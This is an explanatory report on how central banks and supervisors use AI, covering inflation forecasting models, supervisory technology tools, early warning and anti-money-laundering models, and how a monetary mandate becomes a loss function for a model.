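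In *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) describe the forest that the ECB has used in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. It uses 60 variables covering inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. For each quarter of 2025, they compared the forest's 16th-to-84th percentile range for euro area core inflation, which excludes energy and food, with the official staff projection. In the second and fourth quarters, the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range.

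This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only four quarters, and the ECB's own economists chose the comparison. Staff produce the official projection once a quarter but rerun the forest several times, so the later runs had newer data than the projection. The two forecasts also aren't independent, because staff already use the forest to help prepare their short-term inflation forecast. The comparison does support using the forest as a warning. When the official projection is at the edge of the forest's range, staff have a good reason to ask what they have missed.

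A random forest also can't predict values outside the range of its training data, because each prediction is an average of past outcomes. If inflation never exceeded 5 per cent in that data, the forest can't predict 8 per cent.

### What neural networks add

The newest forecasting models use the transformer, the same design as language models, but are trained on numbers. In a traditional model, the weight on last month's oil price stays fixed once an economist has estimated it. A transformer recalculates such weights for every new input, so oil prices can affect its forecast in one episode and not in another.

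Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, present a BIS model of this type. They started with MOIRAI, a general model trained on 27 billion observations, of which only about 0.1 per cent were economic or financial. They then trained it further on 4,925 series from 63 economies. The benchmark was a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which assumes that a series drifts back towards its average:

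next value = average + ρ × (latest value − average)

If average inflation is 2 per cent, the latest figure is 5 per cent and ρ is 0.9, the forecast is 4.7 per cent for next month and about 2.8 per cent for a year ahead.

Koyuncu and colleagues tested the models on 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023 on. The table shows BISTRO's RMSE divided by the AR(1) model's, averaged across countries. A value below 1 means BISTRO was more accurate.

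| Forecast | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |

For unemployment three months ahead, BISTRO's error was 28 per cent smaller than the AR(1)'s. GDP growth followed the same pattern, with BISTRO's error 21 per cent smaller at the shortest horizon but 44 per cent larger at the longest. For inflation, the AR(1) was more accurate at one month, and BISTRO's average gains at three and six months were slight. At twelve months, the ratio of BISTRO's error to the AR(1)'s averaged 1.03, but results varied widely by country. BISTRO's error was about half the AR(1)'s for the United States (0.48) and almost four times as large for Sweden (3.87), and it was smaller in 32 of the 59 economies listed. A central bank would need to check the results for its own country before adopting such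 a model.

The test is also easier for BISTRO than real forecasting would be. Its training data ran from 1984 to 2024 with only the test years removed, so when it forecast 2005 it had already been trained on data from the 2008 financial crisis. Koyuncu and colleagues accounted for publication delays but not for data revisions. They also estimated the AR(1) once at the start of each test period and didn't update it, although updating it would have taken almost no effort.

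MACROCAST avoids most of these objections. Carriero and colleagues first trained a small network on about ten million artificial series, which contained trends, cycles, jumps and spikes but no real data. They then adapted it using more artificial data, simulated by standard economic models estimated on US figures as published at each date. This second step takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it for every past date and keep later information out of the model.

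The model produces a range of outcomes by learning quantiles, the levels that inflation, say, should stay below with a given probability. For each quantile τ, the loss for an outcome y and a prediction q is

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

For the 90 per cent quantile, an outcome 0.2 points above the prediction adds 0.18 to the loss, while one 0.2 points below adds 0.02. Training therefore raises the prediction until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it.

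In a real-time test on about 126 monthly US series, MACROCAST's central forecast was more accurate than an AR(1) model in roughly 80 per cent of the combinations of series and horizon, and in 86 per cent at the one-month horizon. It also did better than a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression, a standard model in which each series depends on the recent past of all the others. These percentages measure how often MACROCAST was more accurate, not by how much, so a model that was often slightly better but sometimes much worse would still score well.

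MACROCAST, which has one million parameters, did at least as well as Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from other researchers that has 120 million. Economic series are short and noisy, so a larger model may have little more to learn from them.

### The inflation of 2021–23

Between 2021 and 2023, prices in many countries rose faster than they had in decades. An AR(1) can't predict such an episode because it always predicts a return to average. Koyuncu and colleagues tested whether BISTRO would do better on US inflation in 2021. With data up to March, before the surge was visible, BISTRO, the AR(1) and MOIRAI all projected inflation near 2 per cent. From June on, BISTRO projected inflation that would last, while the other two projected a quick decline. By December, BISTRO projected that inflation would stay high, which was close to what happened.

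None of the models forecast the inflation surge, but one, BISTRO, projected early that it would persist. That would have been valuable in 2021, when central banks were debating whether the rise was temporary. But BISTRO's training data included 2021. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the model can't have memorised the monthly changes, because the series had no labels, the model was given monthly rather than yearly changes, and its forecasts of those changes differ from the real path. This shows that BISTRO didn't store the series exactly, but not that it would have projected lasting inflation without the 2021 data. Training on that data could have taught it that jumps of this sort tend to persist.

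Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Carriero and colleagues, provide better evidence that flexible models help in unusual times. On US data, Chronos-2 forecast better on average than a Bayesian vector autoregression, most clearly during crises, when old linear relationships break down. However, its training data may have included some of the periods it was forecasting. The ECB's forest provides little evidence about unusual times, because staff began using it when euro area inflation was already near its peak.

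Simple methods compare well with complex ones in ordinary times. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that their model was only about as accurate as surveys of professional forecasters, who combine models with judgement. By the end of the quarter, the average forecast in one such survey, Blue Chip, was closer to the final GDP figure than the official advance estimate was.

### What text adds

Social media posts and newspaper articles are available sooner than official statistics. In one example from the BIS, a random forest identifies social media messages about prices and classifies them as suggesting higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance of these messages provides a measure of the public's inflation expectations weeks before a survey would. Van Dijk and de Winter built a similar measure from financial newspapers and found that it could improve nowcasts of GDP.

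News text probably improves nowcasts most early in a quarter. O'Keeffe and Petrova measured how much survey answers moved their nowcast each week, and found that the effect was strongest at the start of the quarter and fell almost to zero once figures on spending and production had come in. News articles, like survey answers, record impressions rather than output, so a text index may improve the first nowcast of a quarter but add nothing to the last. An average over the whole quarter would hide this difference.

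Language models can also forecast directly, by answering a question about future inflation. Carriero and colleagues cite work by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici in which such forecasts had smaller errors than a survey of professional forecasters at most horizons. Look-ahead bias could partly explain this result.

### How much did each input contribute?

A policymaker who is told that inflation will be 2.6 per cent will want to know why. This is easy to explain with the factor model, because each surprise in the data changes the nowcast by the surprise times a weight, and these changes add up to the total revision. In a random forest or a neural network, the effect of wages may depend on energy prices, so there is no single weight to report.

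Shapley values are a common solution. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game fairly among its players. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the forecast when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. Suppose a model predicts 2.0 per cent with no information about current conditions, 2.3 per cent with wages alone, 2.4 per cent with firms' selling price expectations alone, and 2.6 per cent with both.

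| Order | Contribution of wages | Contribution of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 | 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3 |
| Expectations first | 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 | 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.6, exactly the distance from 2.0 to 2.6. For n inputs the general formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

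where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v is the forecast that the model makes with that set. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With 60 inputs there are about 8 × 10⁸¹ orders, so software uses shortcuts or takes a random sample.

Most models need a value for every input, so removing one takes some care. A common method is to fill the gap with values from other dates and average the model's outputs. If wages and expectations have always moved together, this creates combinations that never occurred, such as high wages with very low expectations, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

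Even a correctly calculated contribution shows only how an input affects the model's forecast, not what drives the economy. In the example, firms may expect to raise prices because wages are going up, in which case wages are ultimately responsible for part of the 0.35 that the calculation assigns to expectations. Or an energy shock may have pushed up both, and the calculation would assign it nothing if energy prices weren't among the inputs. A central bank would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 0.35 that a speech to calm expectations could lower inflation by that much. In a real case, the New York Fed's model gives imports a positive weight because they are a useful signal of growth, even though they are not a source of it.

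The same caution applies to official accounts of what "drives" a forecast. Arce and colleagues report that wages and selling price expectations were the key forces behind revisions to the ECB's core inflation projections in 2025. This explains why the projections changed, but not necessarily why prices rose. Users can also compare BISTRO's forecasts under different assumed paths for oil prices. In these scenarios, a rise in oil prices has a larger medium-term effect on US inflation than a fall of the same size. Koyuncu and colleagues warn that such differences reflect how the variables moved together in the past, "not causal effects".

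### The BIS central bank language models

Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024, *CB-LMs*) retrained BERT and RoBERTa for the BIS on 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches. They hid words in these texts and trained the models to fill them in.

The retrained models were much more accurate on monetary terms in a test of the skill they were trained on, predicting hidden words. The researchers took 100 expressions that central banks often use, hid one word in each, and counted correct guesses. In "Bretton Woods system", for example, the models had to fill in "Woods". The original BERT got 53 right, the original RoBERTa 60 and the retrained models about 90. This shows that retraining taught the models the jargon, which is useful but far from understanding a policy argument.

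The gain was much smaller on a task closer to a central banker's work. Experts labelled 1,243 sentences from the Fed's policy statements between 1997 and 2010 as favouring higher rates, lower rates or neither. After training on 80 per cent of these, the best retrained model classified 84 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary RoBERTa. Retraining BERT brought no clear improvement. On longer news articles about US monetary policy, the largest general-purpose models of 2024 did better than the specialised ones. Gambacorta and colleagues still saw reasons to prefer small models, which cost less to run and which a central bank can run on its own computers without sending confidential text to an outside company.

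Central banks have since moved on to larger general models and to other ways of giving them specialist knowledge. BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) describes growing interest in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model can then use a speech from yesterday without retraining, and staff can check its answer against the passages. Small models have a role again as cheaper versions of large ones for specific tasks, and some central banks are exploring AI agents. Speeches remain a popular subject, and *Mapping the space of central bankers' ideas* (Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025) analyses them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Researchers can then compare what central bankers talk about without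 first deciding which words to count.

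## How do supervisors use AI to find problems at banks and in payments?

Supervisors use AI mainly to read documents, search data and choose which banks, loans or payments a person should examine first. This can shorten the search considerably. But few banks are in serious trouble at any one time and few payments are criminal, so even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms. There is little evidence so far on whether the tools lead supervisors to act differently. This is partly because supervisory models are harder to check than nowcasts, since a supervisor may never learn that a bank it considered sound was hiding bad loans.

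### What the ECB's tools do

The ECB shares a set of AI tools, known as suptech (short for supervisory technology), with the national authorities that supervise banks alongside it. In 2024 there were 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users, according to a summary in the trade publication PostTrade 360 of an article by Elizabeth McCaul, then a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. In 2025 the ECB added large language models to Athena, its main tool for analysing documents, and it has since released AI assistants for data queries and document reviews, according to its 2025 annual report on supervision.

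*Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) describes most of the tools in the table below. The GABI entry is based on PostTrade 360, and the Medusa entry is based on iason, a consultancy.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Data on banks from many internal and external sources | Answers to data queries, including queries in plain language | Supervisors at the ECB and national authorities |
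| Athena | Banks' documents, often in a national language | English translations, summaries, and answers with their sources | Inspectors and other supervisors |
| GABI | Numerical data | Large numbers of regression models | Supervisors who analyse risks |
| Navi | Ownership links and financial exposures | Interactive network diagrams | Supervisors who assess mergers or the spread of losses |
| Delphi | Market indicators and news | Early signs of trouble at a bank | Supervisors who monitor banks |
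| Medusa | Weaknesses that supervisors have found at banks | Help with managing those findings | Supervisors who follow up on them |
| Heimdall | Questionnaires about proposed board members | English translations and possible problems | Experts who assess the candidates |
| OSICredit | Records of individual loans | Data checks and suggestions of which files to open | Inspectors who examine lending |

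During an inspection, a bank may send hundreds of documents. Athena translates them, the inspectors choose the relevant ones and enter a list of questions, and a language model answers with references to the exact sources. An inspector can check a reference in a minute, but that won't reveal whether the model overlooked a memo in another folder that contradicts the answer. To establish that something is missing, such as the board's approval of a risky product, inspectors still have to look for it themselves.

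Searching the data in Agora used to require some knowledge of programming, but a language model can now turn a question into a script that does the search. The script may run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. If a supervisor asks which banks lend most to property developers, for example, the script might count only the money already lent and leave out credit lines that developers could still draw on. The resulting ranking would not show the omission, so someone has to read the script or compare its totals with a figure they trust.

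GABI creates a different risk, because searching through many regressions turns up coincidences. A regression estimates how one quantity, such as loan losses, moves with others, such as unemployment and house prices. Twenty possible explanatory variables can be combined in more than a million ways, far too many for an analyst to try by hand. If none of 1,000 candidate relationships were real, about 50 would still pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. Checking the relationships that pass against later data would remove most of these coincidences.

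Navi helps supervisors see who owns a bank. In the European Union, an investor generally needs approval before acquiring 10 per cent of one. Suppose a fund owns 8 per cent directly and also owns all of a company that holds another 7 per cent. Neither stake reaches 10 per cent, but together they make 15 per cent. A diagram makes this obvious, even with several companies between the fund and the bank. Supervisors also use Navi to see which banks have lent to a struggling investment fund. The ECB's annual report describes a similar use, to examine losses that could spread because of geopolitical shocks.

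Delphi was still in development in May 2025. Hoppe describes alerts based on social media as a future feature, though iason lists social media among the data Delphi uses.

The ECB took 97 days on average to assess proposed board members in 2024, down from 109 in 2023, and Hoppe says that Heimdall contributed to this. The timing fits, because Heimdall's use became widespread in late 2023, but a change in staffing or in the number of applications could also explain part of the 11 per cent fall. The figure also doesn't show whether the assessments became better at identifying unsuitable candidates. Some of the ECB's other time savings come from its more than one hundred software robots, which automate routine steps and have little to do with AI. They complete some tasks up to 15 times faster than people.

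### What other authorities do

Other authorities have built narrower tools, such as ADAM, which the Central Bank of Brazil uses to compare borrowers. ADAM is designed to answer one question about each loan, so an examiner can easily tell what to ask the bank next, whereas a general tool like Athena depends on the inspector's own questions.

Market regulators have a different job, which includes looking for financial weakness and for misconduct such as manipulation. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that they use AI to monitor exposures and communication.

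Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, coined the word suptech in 2017. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), in *Making suptech work*, note that the central bank wanted to supervise more effectively and to reduce financial firms' compliance costs. These aims can conflict, because a model that works better with more data gives the supervisor a reason to ask firms for more reports.

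### How an early warning model scores a bank

An early warning model estimates how likely a bank is to get into trouble within a set period, such as the next two years. Modellers first define trouble. Because failures are rare, they often also count government rescues, forced mergers and cases where a bank's capital fell below the legal minimum. They then collect figures from before each event and from banks that stayed healthy, and train a model to tell the two groups apart.

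A common choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a bank's figures into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented model with two inputs, z might be

z = −4 + 0.4 × (bad loans, in per cent) − 0.3 × (spare capital, in percentage points)

A bank with 2 per cent bad loans and 5 points of spare capital has a z of −4.7 and a probability of failure of about 1 per cent. A bank with 10 per cent bad loans and 1 point of spare capital has a z of −0.3 and a probability of failure of about 43 per cent. If supervisors flag every bank whose probability of failure is above 10 per cent, they flag only the second. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to waste an inspection.

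A random forest can also find combinations that this formula misses, such as rapid loan growth that is dangerous only when a bank depends on short-term funding. But flexible models need many examples, and a country may have had only a few dozen troubled banks in 20 years. Most of those may have failed in the same crisis. A model trained on a property crash will give bad loans a lot of weight and may miss a bank that has good loans but suddenly loses its depositors.

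Supervisors' own actions also distort the data. Suppose a model flags a bank, the supervisor makes it raise capital, and the bank survives. The flag then looks like a false alarm. If modellers retrain the model on such cases without recording what the supervisor did, it will learn that banks of this kind are safe.

Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues at the Bank of Spain that used machine learning in an early warning system. To judge any such system, a supervisor needs to know what share of troubled banks it misses, what share of sound banks it wrongly flags, and how common troubled banks are.

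### Why most flagged banks are sound

In a hypothetical system of 2,000 banks, 20 are in trouble. A model catches 90 per cent of the troubled banks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

| | In trouble | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 flags are right, or about 15 per cent. The model hasn't malfunctioned. There are 99 times as many sound banks as troubled ones, so a small error rate among the sound banks produces more flags than a high success rate among the troubled ones. In general,

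share of flags that are right = (c × p) / (c × p + w × (1 − p))

where p is the share of banks in trouble (the base rate), c is the share of those that the model catches, and w is the share of sound banks that it wrongly flags.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness in this case. The model classifies 1,899 of the 2,000 banks correctly, or 95 per cent. A model that never flagged any bank would classify 99 per cent correctly but would be useless for finding problems.

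The flags are still valuable. Of the 117 banks the model flags, 18 are in trouble, while examiners who picked 117 banks at random would expect to find about one. But the other 99 flagged banks are not in trouble, so a flag is a reason to examine a bank, not to restrict it.

Reducing false alarms would make the flags more reliable than catching the last few troubled banks would. If the model caught all 20 troubled banks, the share of correct flags would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. If it instead wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of sound banks, the share would rise to about 27 per cent.

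A second check can further reduce unnecessary inspections. Suppose analysts review the 117 flagged banks from their desks with the same error rates as the model. They would pass on about 16 troubled banks and 5 sound ones, so roughly three-quarters of the inspections that followed would find a real problem. But the two checks together would miss about four troubled banks, compared with two for the model alone. The calculation assumes that analysts and the model make unrelated mistakes. Analysts who look at the same ratios as the model will tend to repeat its errors, so they should use other information, such as the bank's internal documents.

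### Why money laundering alerts are mostly false

Money laundering means hiding where illegal money came from. Criminals put it into the financial system, move it through layers of accounts and then spend or invest it as if it were legitimate. They may use money mules, people who pass funds on through their own accounts, sometimes without knowing that they are laundering money. Criminals may also use smurfing, which means splitting a large sum into small ones to stay below the amount that banks have to report.

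Commercial banks do most of the monitoring and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Many use fixed rules based on the size, frequency or origin of payments. BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) cites estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of the resulting alerts are false, and attributes this to broad, generic rules. A rule that flags repeated cash deposits just below the reporting limit will catch criminals who split up their cash to avoid being reported, but also a restaurant that deposits its takings every evening.

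The base rate matters even more for payments than for banks. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million payments are criminal. A system that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand legitimate payments produces 800 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 93 per cent of its alerts are false.

Banks also have an incentive to report too many payments, because authorities can punish them for failing to catch illegal ones. BIS warns that over-reporting drains public resources and that some banks close the accounts of whole groups of customers because monitoring them costs more than those customers bring in.

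Even with better rules, a single bank sees only a small part of a laundering network. Money might enter at one bank, pass through mule accounts at five others and leave the country from a seventh. The operator of a payment system, which is sometimes a central bank, can see payments between all of these banks. The customers' own banks know who they are and what they do for a living, but the operator usually doesn't.

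### How Project Aurora tested network methods

Project Aurora tested whether machine learning could find more money launderers by analysing payments across banks and countries. Real payment records are confidential, so the BIS team created synthetic data. The data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies in six countries, who used 29 financial institutions.

The team first mapped who was likely to pay whom, such as employers and staff or shops and customers. A simulator then used the map to generate each day's payments, including who paid whom, how and how much. The team compared the results with another organisation's private payment data and with official statistics. Finally, it added money-laundering schemes. In a typical scheme, money spread out from one account through several layers of others and came together again at the end, and money mules kept a small share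 at each step.

The team compared a set of rules with four types of machine learning model. Three, including logistic regression, learned from examples that the team had labelled as criminal or legitimate. The fourth, an isolation forest, looked for unusual activity without using labels. The team ran each on data from a single institution, then from a whole country, then from all six countries.

The best results came from a graph neural network, which treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. Each account starts with a list of numbers, such as how many others it deals with and how quickly money leaves it. The model then updates every list with information from the accounts next to it:

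new list = f(W × own list + U × average of neighbours' lists)

The weights W and U come from training, and f is a simple non-linear function. Suppose a student receives 900 and sends on 880 the same day. The second payment could be rent. After one update, the student's list also reflects that the sender pays many other accounts. After a second, it reflects that most of those accounts also pass the money on within a day, which looks much more like a network of mules.

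The rules detected at most 25 per cent of the launderers with one institution's data. The machine learning models detected more than twice as many with the same data, and the graph neural network detected about 80 per cent with payment data from all six countries. Much of the improvement in detection therefore came from replacing the rules, which a bank could do without sharing data. Sharing data made more difference to false alarms. Compared with the rules, most of the models trained on labels cut false alarms by about 40 per cent with one institution's data and by about 75 per cent with a country's.

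### What happened when the data were protected

Few banks could legally pool customers' payment data without privacy protections, so the team repeated the test with methods that provide them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that remain encrypted. Local differential privacy adds random noise to records before a bank shares them. In federated learning, each institution trains a shared model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

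Encrypting everything was impractical, even on computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The team instead encrypted the details that identify people and added noise to the payment data. The table compares rules that each institution applies alone with four ways of working together.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | (benchmark) |
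| Protected data pooled within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Protected data pooled across countries | About 75% | About 80% |
| Data pooled within countries, shared model across them | About 70% | Over 75% |
| No pooled data, only a shared model | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

Suppose a bank's rules produce 1,000 alerts, of which 920 are false and the other 80 find a quarter of the 320 launderers. If pooling data across countries matched the best of these results, it would find 240 launderers and cut the false alerts to 184. More than half of the alerts the bank's investigators received would then be right, compared with 8 per cent before.

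Pooling across countries is also the hardest arrangement to set up legally. BIS notes that encrypted records may still count as personal data, because someone with the key can trace them back to an individual. Combining national pools with a shared model seems more realistic. Detection is about five percentage points lower than with cross-country pooling, but payment records stay inside each country. However, each country would still see only its own part of a network.

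### What synthetic data cannot show

The models could find the schemes that the team had put into the experiment's data, but we can't infer from this how many launderers they would find in a real payment system. The team designed the schemes to run through many institutions and countries, so models with cross-border data were bound to have an advantage. The size of that advantage in practice depends on how much real laundering follows the same pattern.

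The models also learned from synthetic data that correctly identified every launderer. A real bank knows only about those who have been caught, often because an old rule flagged them. A model trained on these cases may become very good at finding the kind of criminal the rules already find.

Several other simplifications made the task easier. Every institution recorded payments in the same format with no missing data, no scheme lasted longer than 14 days, and laundering patterns stayed the same over time. Real criminals would change their methods once a new system started to catch them. Some methods hardly show up in payment data. For example, companies can move money abroad by overstating the price of goods, and an investigator would need invoices and shipping records to detect this.

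The team didn't tune the models for best performance, though, so better versions might have found more. BIS recommends trying the models on real payments, over longer periods and alongside existing systems. That would show directly which cases each approach finds and misses.

BIS's *Project Aurora* has begun a second phase. Its web page, last updated in July 2025, describes plans for real-world tests that could grow into a pilot, and invites case studies of privacy methods that organisations have used against financial crime. Until results from real payments are available, the claim that Aurora finds three times as many launderers applies only to simulated launderers. In a related project, Hertha, BIS explored how to find criminal patterns in retail payment systems with as little data as possible.

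### Do these tools change what supervisors do?

There is much more evidence on how many tools supervisors have than on how they use them. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues used a 2024 survey of 112 financial authorities in 97 countries. The survey listed 104 possible uses of suptech. The average authority had about seven tools in operation, but many had none. Tools were most common in the supervision of banks' financial health and rare for newer risks such as cyber attacks and crypto-assets.

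Of the 76 authorities that answered a question about AI, only five (6.6 per cent) had fully deployed AI tools for supervision. Another 34 per cent were exploring or testing them. Use has probably grown since. Central Banking's 2026 figure is 74.3 per cent, but it counts any use of AI in supervision, including summarising documents. Far fewer authorities may have a model that helps to decide which bank to inspect.

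Authorities with a dedicated suptech unit had on average 6.5 more tools in operation than similar authorities without one. The unit may well help, since someone has to maintain a tool after the pilot ends. But an authority that already favors technology is also more likely to set up such a unit, and the survey can't show how much each explanation accounts for the difference.

Gambacorta and colleagues also estimate that authorities with strategies for data, digital transformation and suptech use about 20 more tools than those without. That estimate is hard to accept as it stands, because the average is seven. In the same analysis, each strategy on its own is associated with eight or nine fewer tools in operation. With only 112 respondents, a few very active authorities could produce both results.

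None of these figures shows that supervision has improved, because an authority could have 40 tools that nobody uses, or a single tool that redirects half of its inspections. Gambacorta and colleagues cite research by Prenio in which only a few authorities said that suptech had become integral to their work. They also cite research by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, which used evidence from suptech and found that closer scrutiny made banks take less risk even when the supervisor took no formal action. This suggests that a tool can make a difference if it leads supervisors to ask questions that a bank has to answer.

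A tool's usefulness depends largely on whether it fits into the supervisor's routine. Even an accurate risk score will change little if it arrives after managers have fixed the year's inspection plan, or if supervisors can ignore it without recording why. The ECB (2025) says it is using the gains from suptech to focus resources on the areas that matter most, but hours saved on translation improve supervision only if managers reassign them.

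Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) reported in November that authorities find it hard to combine agility with strong data and governance structures. An authority could test fairly cheaply whether a tool makes a difference. For a year, it could calculate risk scores for every bank but show them to only half of its examination teams, chosen at random. It could then compare which banks each half inspected, what problems they found and how soon the banks fixed them.

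## How does a legal mandate become an objective for a model?

Before a model can recommend an interest rate or choose banks for inspection, someone has to turn a legal mandate into a formula. The laws that govern the Fed and the ECB name goals but don't state how much of one goal to give up for another. Modellers have to choose this trade-off, and a different choice can reverse the model's advice. Researchers have trained software to set interest rates with much smaller losses than the Fed's actual policy, but only in simulated economies and by a measure of loss they chose themselves.

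### What the law leaves open

Under US law, the Fed must promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Fed officials speak of a dual mandate because they expect moderate long-term rates to follow from the other two goals. Under the EU treaties, the ECB's primary objective is price stability. It must also support the Union's general economic policies, whose aims include full employment, but only "without prejudice" to that objective.

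Economists usually reduce such a mandate to a loss function with two terms:

L = (inflation − target)² + w × (unemployment gap)²

The unemployment gap is the difference between actual unemployment and the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The weight w sets how much a one-point gap matters compared with missing the inflation target by one point.

| | US law on the Fed | EU treaties on the ECB | Standard loss function |
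|---|---|---|---|
| Price goal | Stable prices | Price stability | Inflation at a numerical target |
| Employment goal | Maximum employment | Support for general economic policies | An unemployment gap of zero |
| Ranking of the goals | None | Price stability first | The weight w |
| Time allowed | Not stated | Not stated | The modeller's choice |
| Misses above and below target | Not stated | Not stated | Equally bad |
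| Price index | Not stated | Not stated | The modeller's choice |

The central banks have filled some of these gaps themselves. The FOMC chose a target of 2 per cent inflation, which it called "most consistent over the longer run with the Federal Reserve's statutory mandate". In 2020 it switched to inflation that averages 2 per cent over time, so that a period below the target would justify a period above it. It dropped this approach in 2025. The ECB aimed for inflation below, but close to, 2 per cent until 2021. It now aims for 2 per cent over the medium term and considers misses in either direction equally undesirable. The law stayed the same throughout, but a model built for one version of the target would have had the wrong objective under the next.

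The inflation term also depends on how the price index is compiled. The new method for compiling the Fed's preferred index lowers the staff's inflation estimate for August 2026 from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent. This reduces the inflation term from 3.24 to 2.56, or by about a fifth, although shop prices are the same under either method.

Nobody can observe the unemployment gap directly, because the sustainable rate of unemployment has to be estimated. If unemployment is 4.7 per cent, the squared gap is 0.04 with a sustainable rate of 4.5 per cent, but 0.49, about twelve times as large, with a sustainable rate of 4.0 per cent. Squaring the gap also penalises unemployment below the sustainable rate as heavily as unemployment the same distance above it, which many people who care about maximum employment would dispute.

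### How the weight can reverse a ranking

Suppose the inflation target is 2 per cent and a central bank can choose between two outcomes. In outcome A, inflation is 3 per cent and there is no unemployment gap. In outcome B, inflation is 2.2 per cent and unemployment is 1.2 points too high. The loss for A is 1.00 whatever the weight on unemployment, w. The loss for B is 0.04 + 1.44w, so B is better only if w is below two-thirds.

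Published research falls on both sides of that line. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, gave unemployment half the weight of inflation and acknowledged that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, gave equal weights to inflation and the output gap, the percentage by which output differs from its sustainable level. By a rule of thumb called Okun's law, each point of unemployment goes with about two points of output. Squaring turns two into four, so their equal weights correspond to a w of 4.

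| Weight on unemployment | Loss for A | Loss for B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.5 (Wang and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.76 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | A |
| 4 (Hinterlang and Tänzer, converted) | 1.00 | 5.80 | A |

Both teams meant to represent the Fed's dual mandate. Hinterlang and Tänzer knew about the conversion and kept their weight because other research had found that a similar weight made people better off in a model economy. That is a reasonable justification, but it comes from economics rather than the statute.

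No value of w fits the ECB's mandate well. The treaty puts price stability first, but any weight above zero lets a large enough unemployment gap justify missing the inflation target. A modeller could instead require inflation to be within, for example, half a point of the target after two years, and minimise unemployment only among the policies that achieve this. If A and B are the forecasts for that date, only B meets the requirement, so the modeller would choose B regardless of how much weight anyone gives unemployment. However, the modeller also has to choose the half-point margin and the two-year horizon.

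### From a weight to an interest rate

Central bank staff already do calculations of this kind without machine learning. The Bundesbank (2023) describes optimal policy projections, which are interest rate paths optimised to fulfil the mandate. Staff start with an economic forecast based on the interest rates that markets expect, then use a model to find the change in those rates that would reduce the loss most. *A primer on optimal policy projections* (Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with a simple textbook model and with larger ones.

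A simplified example shows what the weight does. Staff forecast inflation of 2.6 per cent and no unemployment gap. In their model, raising the rate path by one point lowers inflation by 0.4 points and raises unemployment by 0.3. For an increase of d points, the loss is

L = (0.6 − 0.4d)² + w × (0.3d)²

and the best increase is

d = 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.09w)

The advice is to raise the path by 1.3 points with a w of 0.25, by 1.0 points with a w of 1, and by 0.5 points with a w of 4. Three economists who agree on the forecast and on how the economy works could still give quite different advice if they chose different values of w.

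A central bank might be able to infer a weight from its past decisions instead of choosing one. *OptScientist* (2026) presents a system that searches for a formula to explain a series of choices. The researchers applied it to quarterly monetary policy decisions, sorted into five classes from large easing to large tightening. In the formula it found, policy follows a hidden target, which a strong economy raises and financial fragility lowers. Past tightening builds momentum but also limits how much further policy goes.

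Such a formula describes what committees did, including their mistakes. Neither of the two mandates mentions financial fragility. The formula also can't fully separate a committee's preferences from its beliefs. A committee that raised rates slowly may have cared a great deal about jobs, or it may have wrongly expected inflation to fall by itself. A model that copied it would be following its values in the first case and repeating its error in the second.

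### Learning an interest rate rule by trial and error

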